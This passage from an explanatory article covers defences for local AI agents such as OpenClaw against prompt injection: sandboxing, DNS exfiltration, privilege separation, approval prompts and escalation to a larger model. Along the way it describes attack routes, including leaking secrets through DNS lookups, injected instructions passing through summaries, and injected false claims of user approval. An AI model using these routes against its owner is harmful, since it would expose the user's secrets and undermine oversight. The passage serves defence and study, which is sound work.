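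It also covers blocking DNS, the service that translates names into network addresses. An agent can leak a short secret by looking up a name that contains it, even if every ordinary connection fails.

Choosing tools was difficult because every candidate Winkler considered had some current security or design problem. A sandbox is also software with flaws, so its owner has to keep it up to date and retest it after changes.

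An agent's network access is easier to restrict when its model is local, because the agent needs to reach only the model server and not an outside provider. Docker describes a similar arrangement for OpenClaw with a 4-bit gpt-oss-20b. The model runs outside the sandbox, the agent can use only the files in its workspace, and a proxy controls its connections. Docker's instructions let the agent connect to the owner's machine, so it would be worth checking which other programs there accept connections.

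#### OpenClaw's settings

OpenClaw has the necessary controls but leaves most of them off. According to its security guide, the agent can run commands on the owner's machine without asking for approval, a default chosen for convenience on a machine with one trusted user. The guide also says the project normally closes reports of prompt injection unless the attack gets past a login, a policy or a sandbox. Anyone running OpenClaw should therefore expect some injections to succeed and rely on those barriers.

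OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* explains how to turn on the sandbox, which by default runs tools in a container with no network and an empty workspace. The owner can add the real workspace with read-only or full access. OpenClaw refuses to connect certain folders that usually hold keys and passwords, including those for remote login and cloud services.

Each restriction limits ordinary work. Without a network, the agent can't install packages. Read-only access disables OpenClaw's tools for writing and editing. The container doesn't inherit the passwords and keys in the owner's environment settings, so skills that need them stop working until the owner supplies them.

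Some sandbox settings are easy to misunderstand. The mode called "non-main" sandboxes group chats and other side conversations but leaves the main one on the owner's machine, so a user who asks for a folder summary there gets no protection. A tool with "elevated" permission runs outside the sandbox. OpenClaw calls the sandbox an imperfect boundary. An owner with something valuable to lose would be better off running the agent on a separate computer or rented server, though they would then have to maintain a second machine.

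#### Its advice on small models

OpenClaw's documentation states, "Do not use older/weaker/smaller tiers for tool-enabled agents or untrusted inboxes." It describes small models as usually fine for chat with trusted input and no tools. If a small model must have tools, the documentation recommends read-only tools, a sandbox for every session, access to as few files as possible and strict allowlists. It also recommends turning off web search and browsing unless the owner tightly controls the input.

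Part of the page's reasoning is questionable. It concludes that robustness rose with capability within a model family, based on the public attack competition, in which Claude Opus 4.5 resisted attacks better than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. On AgentDojo, however, robustness fell as capability rose among Qwen3 and Gemma 4 models.

The recommended limits don't depend on that argument. They are useful with any model, especially one whose response to injections nobody has measured. Under this advice, a small local agent can still summarise, search and sort files, but the tasks that make OpenClaw attractive, such as answering email and running errands on the web, go to a larger model or stay with the user.

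### Separating reading from acting

A less restrictive option is to divide the work between two agents. OpenClaw suggests having an agent without tools read untrusted text and pass a summary to the main agent. The main agent then never sees the original text, but the summary is still free text, so it can include an injected instruction that the main agent may follow.

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) closes this gap by allowing the reading agent to return only numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list. None of these can carry an instruction the attacker wrote.

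One system for fixing bugs reported by strangers uses two agents. The reading agent studies a report and returns, for example, a file name from the repository's own list, a line number and the type of bug. The acting agent then works on that part of the code without seeing the report. A shopping agent gets two scores for each customer review instead of the review itself. The attack success rate fell to zero in both of these case studies and in a third on scheduling.

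The method works with any model that can produce output in a fixed format, so it suits small ones. The developer must know in advance what information a task needs, which is realistic for a bug fixer but much less so for a general assistant. An attacker can also put false information in the fixed format, which could send the agent to the wrong file but couldn't tell it what to do there. For the project folder, the user would read the summary directly, and the acting agent would never see it.

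### Asking the user

The harness can also ask the user for permission before running a risky command. The user knows what they asked for, so they can judge the command better than a program can, but they have to notice the problem every time.

If a user wrongly approves one harmful request in ten, an agent that makes ten such requests has a 65% chance of getting at least one approved. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a reviewer of this kind who also got tired. With no other defence, a completely compromised model always got a severe action through eventually. Refusing every request after the first in a task lowered its success rate to 17.3% and reduced ordinary task completion by about four percentage points. When the strictest program checked each call before the reviewer saw it, no severe action got through.

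The study had no human reviewers, so these figures come from assumptions about how people behave. They still suggest keeping approvals for actions that code can't judge, because a user who is asked about every command will probably stop reading the requests.

A command can also be hard to judge. OpenClaw lets owners approve certain programs permanently, but an approved language interpreter such as Python can run any harmful code included in the command. OpenClaw has a setting that requires separate approval for commands that contain code. It also warns that approvals can't account for everything a program loads while running, and recommends a sandbox where a strong barrier matters.

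### Handing risky decisions to a larger model

A small model could do the routine work and pass risky decisions to a large hosted one. Lan and Kaul (2026) built a version of this for browser agents in *The Cognitive Firewall*. A local component first looks for text the user can't see, such as zero-size letters. It sends the remaining text to a server, where a language model looks for manipulation and plans the next action. Code in the browser then checks the planned request against a list of trusted sites and blocks changes if the user only asked for information.

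Across 1,000 attacks, the local component missed 86.9%, while all three layers together let through 0.88%. The three layers let through 0.67% of attacks adapted to the defence.

This result is better evidence for combining different kinds of check than for using a larger model. It doesn't show that small models are bad at spotting attacks, because the local component checks whether text is visible and isn't meant to judge its intent. Its reported time of about 0.02 milliseconds is also more consistent with fixed rules than with a 3-billion-parameter model reading a page. The model on the server could be GPT-4 or Llama 3 8B, and the latter would run on many laptops.

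Many people choose a local model mainly to avoid sending their documents to a server. A large model that reads the contractor's notes can also follow the instructions injected in them, though less often.

CaMeL's design suggests a better division, since the part that writes the program never reads the files. A hosted model could write the program from the user's request, and the small local model could read the documents. The provider would learn what the user asked for but not what the folder contains. Aljumaily and colleagues cite the original CaMeL results, in which the system solved 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Xu and colleagues used the same small model for both roles, and the average was 24.9%, compared with 59.4% undefended. Better programs from a hosted model would probably recover much of that loss, but their tests didn't include that combination.

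However the work is divided between the small model and the large hosted one, code has to decide when to call the large model. A rule might require a call for every command that uses the network or changes a file outside the working directory. If the small model decides for itself, an attacker can inject a false claim that the user has already approved the action. If the large model is unavailable, the agent should wait, because falling back on the small model would let an attacker's command through unchecked.
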